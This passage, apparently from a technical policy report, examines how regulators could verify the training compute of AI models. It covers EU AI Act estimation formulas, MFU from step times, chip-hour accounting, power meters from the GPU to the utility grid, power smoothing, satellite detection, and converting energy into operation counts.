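Where it can, Epoch counts operations from the model's design and training data, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token, because that avoids guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators try the hardware-based method first, because it works with any training technique and reveals less about the model. A regulator could also check the number of chips and hours with a cloud company, whereas developers may treat parameter counts and dataset sizes as trade secrets. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Epoch mostly has to guess utilisation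 when developers don't publish it, but a regulator can demand the figure.

In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) lets companies use either method, or any other that meets its standard of accuracy. Its hardware-based formula is the accounting identity:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips here, not the number of parameters. L is the duration in seconds, H the peak performance of each chip, and U the average "GPU utilisation". The Commission applies the formula to two unnamed models. It estimates about 10^23 FLOP for an image generator trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. Both calculations assume a utilisation of 50%, the top of Epoch's range. At 25%, the average in NVIDIA's sample of H100 jobs, both results would halve.

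The Commission doesn't define "GPU utilisation" any further. If a company entered the percentage that nvidia-smi reports, it could greatly overstate its compute. MFU is the most sensible reading, because the Commission lets companies leave out recomputed activations, which HFU would include. The Commission also tells companies to count all operations equally, whatever their number format, so FP8 operations count in full.

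A company's estimate must be accurate, in its own best judgement, to within 30% of the figure it reports. If the company knows its chip count, peak performance and running hours exactly, utilisation can account for the whole margin, so a reported utilisation of 40% could be anything from 28% to 52%. The company must document its method, its assumptions and their uncertainty. According to the European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement.

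The compute that counts under the AI Act also differs from the total a cluster performed. The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate private synthetic training data, including those for samples the developer discards. It leaves out model evaluations, exploratory research and the training of reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. An outsider who applies the identity to a whole cluster therefore includes work that doesn't count. Heim and colleagues treat a customer's total as an upper limit on any single job, but the limit holds only for the clusters in that total, and a customer may rent from several companies.

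Such budgets can be rough. Heim and colleagues estimated that reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. Given the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, that many chips would perform 1.6 × 10^26 operations in the same time at the same utilisation, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26.

Erben and colleagues propose that companies calculate their compute both ways and combine the results with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. The two methods usually agree, and in the comparison Erben and colleagues cite, the results differed by at most a factor of two. A twofold gap can still matter near a threshold, since one estimate could be 0.8 × 10^25 and the other 1.6 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues also suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That is a very loose test,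 because the EU and Californian thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten. Both estimates would come from the company, and Erben and colleagues accept that comparing them would not detect fraudulent reporting.

### Working out MFU from the step time

A verifier may be able to calculate MFU instead of assuming it. This requires a description of the model from the operator and an independent measurement of how long each training step takes, perhaps from a regular cycle in the power draw. For a dense model with N parameters:

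MFU = (6N × tokens per step) ÷ (step time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Suppose the operator of the 16,384 H100s declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 16 million tokens per step, and the verifier observes a step every six seconds:

Operations per step: 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^7 = 3.84 × 10^19

Capacity per step: 6 × 16,384 × 989 × 10^12 = 9.72 × 10^19

MFU = 3.84 × 10^19 ÷ 9.72 × 10^19 = 39.5%

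If training continues at that pace for 90 days, the cluster completes 1.296 million steps, or 5.0 × 10^25 operations. This total is the operations per step multiplied by the number of steps, so the verifier doesn't need to know the number of chips or their peak throughput.

A verifier can then use MFU to check whether the declaration is plausible. If the steps took two seconds, the declared work would require an MFU of 118%, so the declaration or the measurement would have to be wrong. If they took 20 seconds, MFU would be 12%, which is possible but low enough that the verifier would want to know why.

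The calculation depends on several things that the step time can't confirm:

- The declared number of parameters and tokens per step must be correct. An error of 20% in either produces an error of 20% in the MFU and in the total.
- The sequences must be short enough for 6N to be a fair count, or the verifier must add the attention term. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.
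- Training must update all of the model's weights. Fine-tuning sometimes keeps part of a model frozen, and Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six.
- The cycle that the verifier observes must be one complete step. If the chips process each batch in four parts and the verifier mistakes one part for a step, the calculated MFU will be four times too high.
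- All the chips in the calculation must be working on the declared job, in the declared number format. Mistakes here change the MFU but not the total.

The Commission seems to make a mistake about sequence length in a footnote to its guidelines. It accepts the 6N rule for a dense transformer whose parameter count is much larger than a twelfth of its context length in tokens. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, the model's width, not its parameter count, has to be much larger than that. A billion-parameter model with a context of 131,072 tokens easily passes the Commission's test, although attention could account for most of its computation.

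Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check the declared operations by analysing the model and code on machines that protect the operator's secrets, or by rerunning samples of the training while software or hardware counters record the operations. Either method would give a reliable figure for how much work the declared job required, but would not show whether the job needed all the chip time that the operator attributed to it.

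### Accounting for the chip time

Baker and colleagues address that gap with a form of compute accounting. Heim and colleagues had introduced the term for estimating how much compute a customer used. Baker and colleagues use it for comparing the total with the work the operator has declared. In one version of their proposal, the verifier counts the hours for which the chips were active and estimates the highest MFU that the declared work could have reached on them. The declared work then accounts for this much chip time:

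chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per chip-hour × achievable MFU)

Suppose the 16,384 H100s were active for the full 90 days, or 35.4 million chip-hours. The operator declares a run that used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies an MFU of 30%. A verifier who believes 45% was achievable would expect the run to need only 23.6 million chip-hours, which leaves a third of the chip time, 11.8 million hours, unexplained. At 45% MFU, the cluster could have done another 1.9 × 10^25 operations in those hours, nearly twice the AI Act's threshold.

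The unexplained share of time is 1 − (declared MFU ÷ achievable MFU), so it depends heavily on the verifier's estimate of achievable MFU. If an operator declares 30%, the unexplained share is 14% when the estimate is 35% and 40% when it is 50%. Baker and colleagues want the verifier to choose a high estimate, so that an operator cannot gain unaccounted compute by running more efficiently than the verifier assumed. However, honest operators may then be unable to account for time they merely used inefficiently.

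### Predicting the achievable MFU

Baker and colleagues list predicting a chip's utilisation as an open problem. They say it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. For a rough estimate, they suggest looking at the utilisation similar jobs have achieved on similar clusters. A theoretical model of the job could give a more precise estimate, though they expect significant error to remain.

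The first method depends on which jobs the verifier considers similar. NVIDIA's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3's design forced an even split of work and reached twice the MFU of Beam, another mixture-of-experts model. A verifier who assumed Beam could match NVIDIA's result would be unable to explain half of Beam's chip time, even though nothing in Reflection's account suggests that the cluster did other work.

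Achievable MFU also rises as software improves. In NVIDIA's 2022 tests, a better way of handling activations raised MFU on the same model and chips from about 43% to 56%. For a training run using the newer software, a compute estimate that assumed the older MFU would have been nearly a quarter too low.

A theoretical estimate could start with losses that are easy to calculate. An H100 that slows down under heavy load may reach only 74% of its published BF16 peak. If engineers divide the model among 16 groups of chips and feed it 32 small batches per step, pipeline idle time leaves the chips working 68% of the time. Together, these limit MFU to about 50%, before counting network or memory losses. Splitting each group's share of the model into four sections keeps the chips working 90% of the time and raises the limit to 66%.

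The verifier therefore has to decide whether "achievable" means achievable with the operator's own set-up or with the best one available. Under the first standard, every inefficiency in the set-up counts as legitimate. Under the second, honest engineers could be left with unexplained time because they hadn't found the best set-up, or because it didn't suit their network.

Low utilisation can have many innocent causes. Operators may give up throughput so that users get faster replies, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. A new cluster may fail often and take time to recover. The software may be immature, or contain a mistake like the debugging option that slowed NVIDIA's robotics model. The time of day also has a small effect. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's observation that throughput varied by 1% to 2% over the day during Llama 3's training.

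These causes are common enough to threaten the whole method. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly reach an MFU of around 50%. That may be true of well-tuned runs, but ordinary training on a group of NVIDIA's clusters averaged about 20%. If a verifier took 45% as achievable, more than half of the chip time on such clusters would be unexplained, and the verifier would spend most of its effort investigating inefficiency.

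To reduce such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier use an MFU that engineers can reach in practice instead of a large overestimate, and help operators reach it, perhaps with compensation. They recognise that this help would transfer technology, which could be politically awkward between rival states. They also suggest comparing the job's power draw with what the verifier expects. A software change that raised MFU above the verifier's estimate might also change the power draw, so this comparison could support the MFU check.

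Another version of their proposal doesn't require an achievable MFU. The verifier would estimate the hardware operations from measurements such as power draw, then limit how many of them the operator can attribute to each model operation. If the verifier allowed no recomputation, a quarter of the hardware operations in a run with full recomputation would be unaccounted for. Banning recomputation would remove that problem, but Baker and colleagues say it would make training substantially less efficient. The problem doesn't normally arise in inference, which has no backward pass. The verifier would still have to convert energy into operations, which has large uncertainties.

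A trusted counter on each chip would remove the need to estimate utilisation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to AI chips, inside a tamper-evident enclosure. The processor could count the operations in a training run that uses many chips without revealing the model. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with the processor built in would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers began work. Adding the processor to existing chips would be faster.

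## Where power can be read, from the chip to the satellite

Until chips carry trusted counters, a verifier will probably have to measure a data centre's power draw to get independent evidence of its work. The meter could sit anywhere between the chip and the power station. Near the chip, it can record rapid changes in the power drawn by a few processors. Further out, it covers more processors but measures only their total draw, plus that of everything else on the same supply.

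### Meters inside the site

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, published by Meta (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), describes in unusual detail how electricity reaches the company's chips. It covers a 150-megawatt (MW) site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs in five buildings. Utility power enters each building through main switchboards, which can carry about 3 MW each. Smaller switchboards pass it to panels limited to 197.5 kilowatts (kW) each, and each panel feeds several racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. The power supply in each rack then converts it to direct current for 36 GPUs and the equipment around them.

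Other researchers have measured power closer to the chip. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered a server with eight H100s through its rack's power distribution unit. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, logged, ten times a second, the power reported by H100s and the CPUs beside them. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can report power as often as every millisecond, but Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, explain that reliable readings come only every 100 milliseconds. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the current flowing into a GPU, which a probe can sample far faster, and its dataset of H200 traces holds 10 million readings a second.

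| Where the meter is | How often it reports | Accuracy | What the reading includes | Who must agree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU's own sensor | Every 1 to 100 milliseconds | Within about 5% | One GPU and its memory | Operator | Choukse and colleagues; Vercellino and colleagues |
| GPU's supply cable | 10 million times a second | Depends on the probe | One GPU card, with its voltage converters | Operator | *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* |
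| Rack's distribution unit | Every minute | Depends on the unit | Whole servers, with CPUs, fans and network cards | Operator | Latif and colleagues |
| Rack's power supply | Every few seconds, as one-second averages | Reads high | One rack, with conversion losses | Operator | Ardestani and colleagues |
| Power panel | Every 3 seconds at best | Better than the rack's supply | Several racks, some of them only for cooling | Operator or landlord | Ardestani and colleagues |
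| Utility's billing meter | Every 15 minutes or every hour | 0.1% to 0.5% | The whole site, with cooling and every tenant | Utility, or a legal order | *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* |

A power log shows a training cycle only if its readings are frequent enough. A panel meter that reports every three seconds would miss a one-second cycle but would take six or seven readings during one of DeepSeek-V3's 20-second steps. A log with one reading a minute would show neither. A verifier could not tell training from a GPU stress test using the readings that Latif and colleagues logged, because the server's median draw was 7.92 kW while it trained a model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 7.97 kW while the stress test multiplied matrices.

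Power meters often take measurements more frequently than monitoring systems record them. Meta's rack power supplies output a measurement every tenth of a second, but their software averages the measurements over a second, and the site's monitoring system records a value only every few seconds. A verifier might therefore learn a good deal more from existing equipment by getting the data before the software averages it, if the operator allowed it.

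Accuracy is harder to fix. Ardestani and colleagues compared readings from the rack power supplies with those from an oscilloscope on a rack's input and from sensors in the panels, and found that the power supplies consistently read too high. They suspect this is deliberate, because a low reading could lead someone to overload a circuit. They corrected for it by taking the 70th percentile of each minute's readings, which brought the racks' total close to the panel's figure. An error in one direction does not average out over a long run, so a verifier would need a similar comparison before trusting a total from rack readings.

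GPUs also account for a smaller share of the reading when power is measured further from the chip. They take more than 70% of the power in Meta's racks. For a large AI cluster, *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European think tank interface, puts servers at 55% to 65% of facility power at peak and GPUs alone at about 40%. Storage, networking and cooling make up much of the rest, and cooling changes with the weather. Meta set aside 300 kW for cooling on each 3 MW switchboard, but the equipment sometimes needed more than expected on hot days. A verifier who subtracted a fixed 10% for cooling would mistake the extra power used in a heatwave for computing.

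The fastest changes in power draw disappear close to the chip. A GPU can exceed its rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time, and Choukse and colleagues say that engineers usually design racks so that these peaks don't get past the power supply. Ardestani and colleagues found that even in synchronised training, different GPUs reach their peaks a few milliseconds apart, which smooths the total further. Only the slower changes that thousands of chips make together reach a building's switchboard.

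### What servers and whole sites draw

AI servers rarely draw their rated maximum power. Latif and colleagues tested an eight-GPU server with a rated maximum of 10.2 kW. It drew 1.86 kW when idle and reached 8.48 kW when they stressed its GPUs and CPUs together.

The server's draw also depended on how the engineers set up the job. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with the same number of passes over the same data. The server drew a median of 4.68 kW with 512 images in each batch and 6.26 kW with 4,096. The small-batch run took five times as long, so it used more energy despite its lower power: 123 kWh, compared with 30 kWh for the large-batch run. That is about four times the energy for essentially the same model FLOPs.

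Serving a model can take nearly as much power as training one, so a high power reading alone is weak evidence of training. The servers that Vercellino and colleagues tested each had four H100s and two CPUs, with a combined rating of 3.52 kW. When one server answered questions with Llama 3 70B, its draw levelled off near 2.8 kW at about 25 prompts a second. When sixteen such servers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion, their total draw varied between about 12 and 48 kW, or 0.75 to 3 kW each.

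Vercellino and colleagues then used these recordings to simulate a year at two data centres, a 10 MW site whose customers train and fine-tune models and a 1 MW site that only serves models. Excluding cooling, the 10 MW site never drew much more than 7.3 MW and the 1 MW site never exceeded 0.8 MW, even with every server occupied.

At the larger simulated site, average power rose in a straight line with the share of servers that had a job, from 2.38 MW at 20% to 5.91 MW at 80%. The line starts at about 1.2 MW, which is what the 2,840 servers would draw if they were all idle. It is so straight because each type of job had a fixed power profile in the simulation. A verifier who doesn't know the mix of jobs couldn't use average power to tell a site with half its servers on heavy work from one with all of them on light work.

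The daily pattern is not much more help in telling inference from training. Demand at the inference site rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., as customers' habits would suggest, but the training site also had a daily pattern because people submit jobs during the day. At both sites, the pattern faded as the servers filled up.

Power draw at Meta's site also depends on how Meta manages its power supply. A GB200 can draw 1,200 watts, but Meta limits its chips to 1,020 watts because more chips running slower can do more work on the same supply. When a switchboard or panel approaches its limit, a control program lowers the GPUs' power limits until the load falls. In one test, Ardestani and colleagues started a heavy job that lasted a minute. Average power on servers running less important jobs fell by about 7%, and the lower limits on their GPUs stayed in place for another six minutes. A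 verifier monitoring one of those jobs would have seen its power fall because of a different job on the same circuit.

### Why training makes power swing

The simulated sites ran many jobs at once, none on more than 16 servers. A single training run across tens of thousands of GPUs draws power differently, because the chips go through each step together. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA say that a GPU can be close to its maximum power while it calculates and close to idle while it exchanges gradients. The chips' swings add up instead of cancelling out, and on a large site they can reach tens or even hundreds of megawatts. In a trace from a large training job on H100 racks, most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

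The depth of the swings depends on how much of the communication takes place during the arithmetic. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume a milder case, in which power drops by 30% on average during the exchange and the heavy phase fills 55% to 80% of each cycle. Power also dips, less often, when the cluster saves a copy of the model in case of a failure. Inference does not create similar patterns across a facility, according to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026).

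Grid engineers worry about these swings because parts of the power system have natural frequencies. If a load rises and falls at one of those frequencies, the oscillation can grow with each cycle. According to Choukse and colleagues, long transmission lines respond below 1 Hz, neighbouring generators between about 1 and 2.5 Hz, and the shafts of large turbines from about 7 Hz upwards. In January 2019, power swings of about 200 MW at a faulty plant in Florida drove an oscillation that stopped only when operators took the plant out of service. A large training job could cause larger swings than that. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, has expressed concern about AI workloads for this reason.

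Ko and Zhu simulated the effect on a simplified model of the grid in western North America. They added seven data centres of one gigawatt each and let a fifth of each site's load fluctuate with AI work. The grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, swung by up to 0.2 Hz from peak to trough, and by more than 0.4 Hz when they halved the generators' inertia, the steadying effect of their heavy spinning parts. The swings were worst when the training cycle matched a frequency at which the model grid was already unstable. When they replaced some generators with renewable plants, the grid had even less inertia, but there was no such match near 1 Hz and the swings were smaller than in the original case.

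### What smoothing leaves for a verifier

Utilities may therefore limit how fast a data centre can change its demand and how far that demand can fluctuate from moment to moment. NVIDIA adds that power stations can take from one to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise. Operators smooth the load to stay within the utilities' limits, which also suppresses the cycle that a verifier would look for.

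Meta uses software that keeps GPUs busy with extra arithmetic when the training job leaves them idle. This extra work can draw up to about 800 watts per GB200 and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that the software "completely mitigated" the power pulses on a training cluster spread across a region. Microsoft's version reduces speed by less than 5% but needs a good deal of CPU time to monitor the GPUs. The cloud company Oracle also smooths power draw in software, which it describes in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*.

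NVIDIA builds power smoothing into the GB200. The operator sets how quickly power may rise and fall, a minimum power level while the job is running, and how long that minimum stays in place after work stops. According to Choukse and colleagues, the minimum can be no higher than 90% of the chip's rated power, and short peaks can't be held below 110%. Power can therefore fluctuate by 20% of the chip's rating even at the tightest setting, and by more if the minimum is lower. On a 100 MW job, that 20% would be 20 MW, enough to break a strict utility's limit and probably enough for a verifier to notice.

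Sources disagree about how long the GB200's power-smoothing feature lasts. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle says the smoothing built into some newer NVIDIA racks wears out after one to two years, depending on use. If Oracle is right, operators have a reason to switch it on only when they need it. The same job could then produce different power traces in different months, which matters to a verifier who compares new traces with earlier ones.

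The third option is energy storage in the rack. It charges when the GPUs' power use dips and discharges when it peaks, so the racks draw steady power from the building even though the GPUs' use still fluctuates. Choukse and colleagues favour combining storage with smoothing on the GPU, because storage large enough to cover the start and end of a job would be very expensive.

The operator's choice of method determines where a verifier can still detect the cycle. With storage in the rack, a meter at the building's switchboard records a flatter load, but a meter between the storage and the GPUs still records the full cycle. Moving the meter closer to the chip helps much less when the operator uses extra arithmetic or a power floor, because these methods steady the chip's own draw.

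The smoothing methods also add different amounts of energy to the total. Storage wastes little, but when Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% floor on their H100 trace, the run used 10.5% more energy for the same training. A verifier who converted that total into operations without allowing for the floor would overestimate the computing by about a tenth. Other errors in the conversion are larger, so smoothing weakens evidence about the type of work more than evidence about its amount.

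Some larger events, such as a job starting, stopping or failing, should also remain visible after smoothing, because they still change a site's demand, only more gradually. A cycle too faint to see on a chart may still show up in a long record, because a repeated pattern builds up over time and random noise does not. Kimpson and colleagues found that a passive meter could detect synchronous training, but Meta's result suggests that ordinary smoothing could make the cycle much weaker. A utility may require smoothing, so a flat trace would not be a sign of bad faith.

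### Readings from the grid

A utility's billing meter is useful to a verifier because the operator doesn't own it. The utility needs an accurate total for billing, and the verifier could use the same total to check the meters inside the site. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, about 85% of commercial meters in the United States already record use every 15 minutes or every hour. These readings are far too infrequent to show training steps, but they do show how much energy a site used and how steadily.

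Steady power use can help inspectors find AI chips because most businesses close at night. By the study's calculation, 16 H100s and their cooling would draw around 26 kW, roughly as much as 20 American homes. One draft treaty would require registration at about that size. If the chips ran day and night, their average load would be close to their peak. Of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had an average above 90% of their peak in a typical month. If the same share held for the 943,000 or so US commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW, inspectors would have about 7,000 to look into. The true number may be far lower, because a nationally representative model of US buildings contains almost none with such a steady load.

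Utilities already look for hidden loads this way. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose power draw averaged more than 3.8 kW. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. The study estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW, about as much as the small AI cluster.

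A meter further up the network covers more customers, so one load may not stand out. Power leaves a local substation on lines called feeders, which have protective equipment that also measures the load. The study puts the accuracy of those measurements at 6 to 18 kW, so a cluster that draws 26 kW is near the limit of what they can detect. Meters are usually much better at detecting a change than at measuring an absolute level. At the California Institute of Technology, two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their official rating.

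Other customers' equipment limits what the verifier can see. At a campus meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary loads switched on and off in steps of 30 to 53 kW during the day, which would easily mask the cluster. At night, a 26 kW step was seven to eight times the background noise. Subtracting the readings of meters further down the network made the step visible by day as well, at five to seven times the noise. The test used ordinary campus loads, not a real AI cluster, and covered the moment when a load turns on.

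Larger sites could be detectable from much further away. In Ko and Zhu's simulation, the grid's frequency followed swings in the data centres' demand fairly closely when those swings occurred at around 1 Hz, with a coherence above 0.6 (1 is a perfect match). For slower swings, the grid's own instabilities dominated and the match was poor. A sensor many kilometres away might therefore detect that large training runs were under way somewhere on the network. It would be a poor way to estimate how much any one site was computing, because its reading would combine every site and the grid amplifies some frequencies far more than others.

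All of this depends on access to the grid's data. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* notes that commercial customers in the United States have weaker protection from searches than households do, and that officials can sometimes use an administrative warrant. Abroad, the verifier would need the cooperation of the country it was checking, whose government might own the utility. The study limits its conclusion to domestic cases in which the inspector can trust the measurements.

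### Satellites, heat and the difference between capacity and use

Satellites can observe data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that an outsider could use them to find data centres as small as about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. They base this mainly on one test, in which a classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. The test included too few small data centres to determine the limit exactly.

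Cooling equipment is the most useful clue. A site with 10,000 H100s could fit on about 2,000 square metres, but it would normally need large chillers or rows of cooling towers to remove its heat. Only 3% of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building is unusual. Smaller clusters are harder to spot, because the cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that on the roof of a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a shipping container. The clue also depends on the site's design. Meta's 150 MW site has no central liquid cooling, although buildings of that size are easy to spot in other ways.

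Aircraft and drones give a sharper picture of the same equipment, but a government can refuse them entry to its airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten think that observers can't rule out a site hidden by its operator, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's site estimates can be off by a factor of two when they are based on cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities in its catalogue hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch looks only for large sites. By following sales and company records instead, Epoch could link 15.7 million of the chips to an owner, though not necessarily to a building.

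An image of a chiller shows how much heat a site was built to remove, but not how hard the chips are working. In a simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, a 10 MW site drew an average of 2.4 MW when a fifth of its servers had jobs and 5.9 MW when four-fifths did. The building and its equipment would look the same from above in both cases.

Thermal images could in principle come closer to showing use, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. But converting the heat in an image into megawatts is difficult, because wind and air temperature change how warm a surface looks, cooling towers carry much of the heat away in water vapour, and an image captures only a moment. Koopmanschap and Barten put infrared and ordinary satellite images in one category, and they base their size limit on the shape of the equipment, not its temperature. No published test seems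 to have estimated an AI data centre's load from its heat and checked the estimate against a meter.

Utility records show how much electricity a site uses, but not what it uses it for. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady 10 MW load could belong to a smelter, a chip factory or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. Even when the verifier knows that a site is an AI data centre, they can't determine its computing capacity from its power capacity alone. Meta's planners calculated that 150 MW could supply 108,000 H100s, or 86,000 GB200s running at 80% of their rated power. The GB200 cluster would do 1.9 times as much work.

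## Converting energy into a count of operations

Since every operation takes some electricity, a verifier with a reliable energy reading could try to estimate the number of operations by dividing the reading by the energy a chip uses per operation. If each operation always used one picojoule (pJ, a trillionth of a joule), chips that used 10^13 joules would have done 10^25 operations, enough to reach the AI Act's threshold.

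Energy cannot be converted into a count of operations at a fixed rate, because the energy used per operation depends on the number format, the values of the numbers, where the chip stores them and the voltage it runs at. In laboratory tests, one A100 used 25 times as much energy per operation on its most energy-intensive work as on its least.

### From switching transistors to joules per operation

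A chip's transistors act as switches. When they change state, the chip charges or discharges the tiny capacitances (stores of electric charge) in its circuits, and the energy this takes rises with the square of the voltage. The standard formula for a chip's power is

P = αCV²f + P_static

C is the total capacitance of the chip's logic, α the fraction of it that switches in a clock cycle, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. P_static is the power the chip draws whether or not it is calculating, partly because some current leaks through transistors that are switched off.

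In their energy study, Kimpson and colleagues rewrite this formula in terms of operations. If a chip completes n operations per clock cycle, its operation rate is F = n × f, and the formula becomes

P = rF + P₀, where r = α × (C ÷ n) × V²

Here r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the overhead, which includes static power, cooling and moving data in and out of the machine. Clock frequency doesn't directly affect r. If the voltage stays the same, a chip at half speed does half as many operations per second and uses the same energy for each one. But chips usually lower their voltage when they slow down, so the energy per operation tends to fall as well.

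Adding up power over time and rearranging gives the conversion a verifier needs:

operations = (total energy − overhead energy) ÷ average energy per operation

The meter measures only the total energy, so the verifier has to estimate the other two quantities. The result is a count of hardware operations, including any that the chips repeated.

Overhead also varies. The A100 drew 63 watts before any program had loaded and 96 watts just after a heavy job, then settled to 77 watts over the next few readings.

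Kimpson and colleagues tested whether power rises linearly with the operation rate by running ten sizes of matrix multiplication. The fastest did at least 60 times as many operations per second as the slowest. A straight line fitted well (R² = 0.99) for the sizes limited by arithmetic, but much less well when they included the sizes limited by memory access. Each kind of work has its own value of r, so a line fitted to many kinds gives an average value that may be wrong for all of them.

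### Four causes of variation

The main experiment measured how much r can vary. Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers on the A100, and each multiplication took about 17 billion operations. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data, and divided the energy used by the number of operations. To isolate the effect of one factor, they held the other two fixed and compared the settings that used the most and least energy per operation.

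Number format had by far the largest effect on the energy used per operation, changing it by a factor of 13.5. Multiplying long numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying short ones, so 8-bit integers (INT8) used the least energy and 32-bit numbers (FP32) the most. The two 16-bit formats were close together in between.

The energy a calculation takes depends on how software carries it out as well as on its nominal number format. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) tested a method on NVIDIA's GB200 that builds FP32 multiplications out of BF16 ones. The chip drew more power than with ordinary FP32 arithmetic but finished in less than half the time, and for large matrices it was about 40% more energy-efficient.

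The energy per operation varied by a factor of 1.88 depending on the data values. If a multiplier receives the same bits in every cycle, few of its transistors switch, so matrices full of zeros used the least energy. Random numbers chosen to resemble the data in a real model used about as much energy as a pattern in which every bit flipped each time. Ordinary training therefore probably uses energy near the top of this range, unless many of its values are zero.

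Other tests have found effects of similar size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, cites tests in which Bhalachandra and colleagues measured 64-bit matrix multiplication on an A100. The chip drew 67% more power with random values than with fixed ones and ran about 4% slower, so each operation used roughly 1.7 times as much energy.

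In the A100 experiment, fetching the matrices from main memory each time, rather than keeping them in the chip's cache, made a difference of only 4%. The difference is this small only for large matrix multiplications, in which the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses published A100 measurements of 0.70 pJ for a 16-bit matrix operation and 105 pJ for fetching one byte from main memory. In the 16-bit version of the experiment, the chip performs about 1,000 operations for each byte it fetches, so fetching adds only about 0.1 pJ per operation.

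When a chip generates text for a single user, it fetches each two-byte (16-bit) weight for just two operations per token. Fetching therefore takes about 105 pJ per operation, 150 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Serving 100 users together would cut the fetching energy to about 1 pJ per operation. Karfakis and colleagues found that a mix of training and inference jobs of nearly the same duration on A100s differed by up to 6.6 times in energy per GPU.

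Voltage is the least certain of the four. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't set the clock speed on the cluster they used, and the speed stayed within 3% throughout the main experiment. They therefore assumed that voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5.

*Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on newer chips, voltage hardly changes at low clock speeds but rises steeply near the maximum clock speed. Large matrix multiplications often push NVIDIA's B200 to its power limit of about 1,000 watts. The chip then lowers its clock speed and voltage until its power is back within the limit.

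A chip's power limit makes it hard to infer the operation rate from a power meter. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that used 5.6% less energy than NVIDIA's best program for the same multiplication, mostly by moving less data. The chip still drew 1,000 watts, but the saving let it finish 5.2% sooner. A meter would have given the same reading for both programs, even though their operation rates differed by about 5%.

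### What one kilowatt-hour could mean

Across all 60 combinations in the A100 experiment, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for INT8 zeros to 19.5 pJ for FP32 numbers with constantly changing bits. Within FP16, a common 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. One kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) could therefore correspond to very different amounts of computing:

| Work on the A100 | Energy per operation | Operations per kilowatt-hour |
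|---|---|---|
| INT8, all zeros | 0.786 pJ | 4.6 × 10^18 |
| FP16, cheapest | 1.10 pJ | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| FP16, most expensive | 2.19 pJ | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| FP32, most expensive | 19.5 pJ | 1.8 × 10^17 |

Even a verifier who knows that the work used FP16 can only narrow the operation count to a twofold range. If a cluster of A100s used 5 gigawatt-hours on FP16 multiplications, it did between 0.8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^25 operations, a range that includes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

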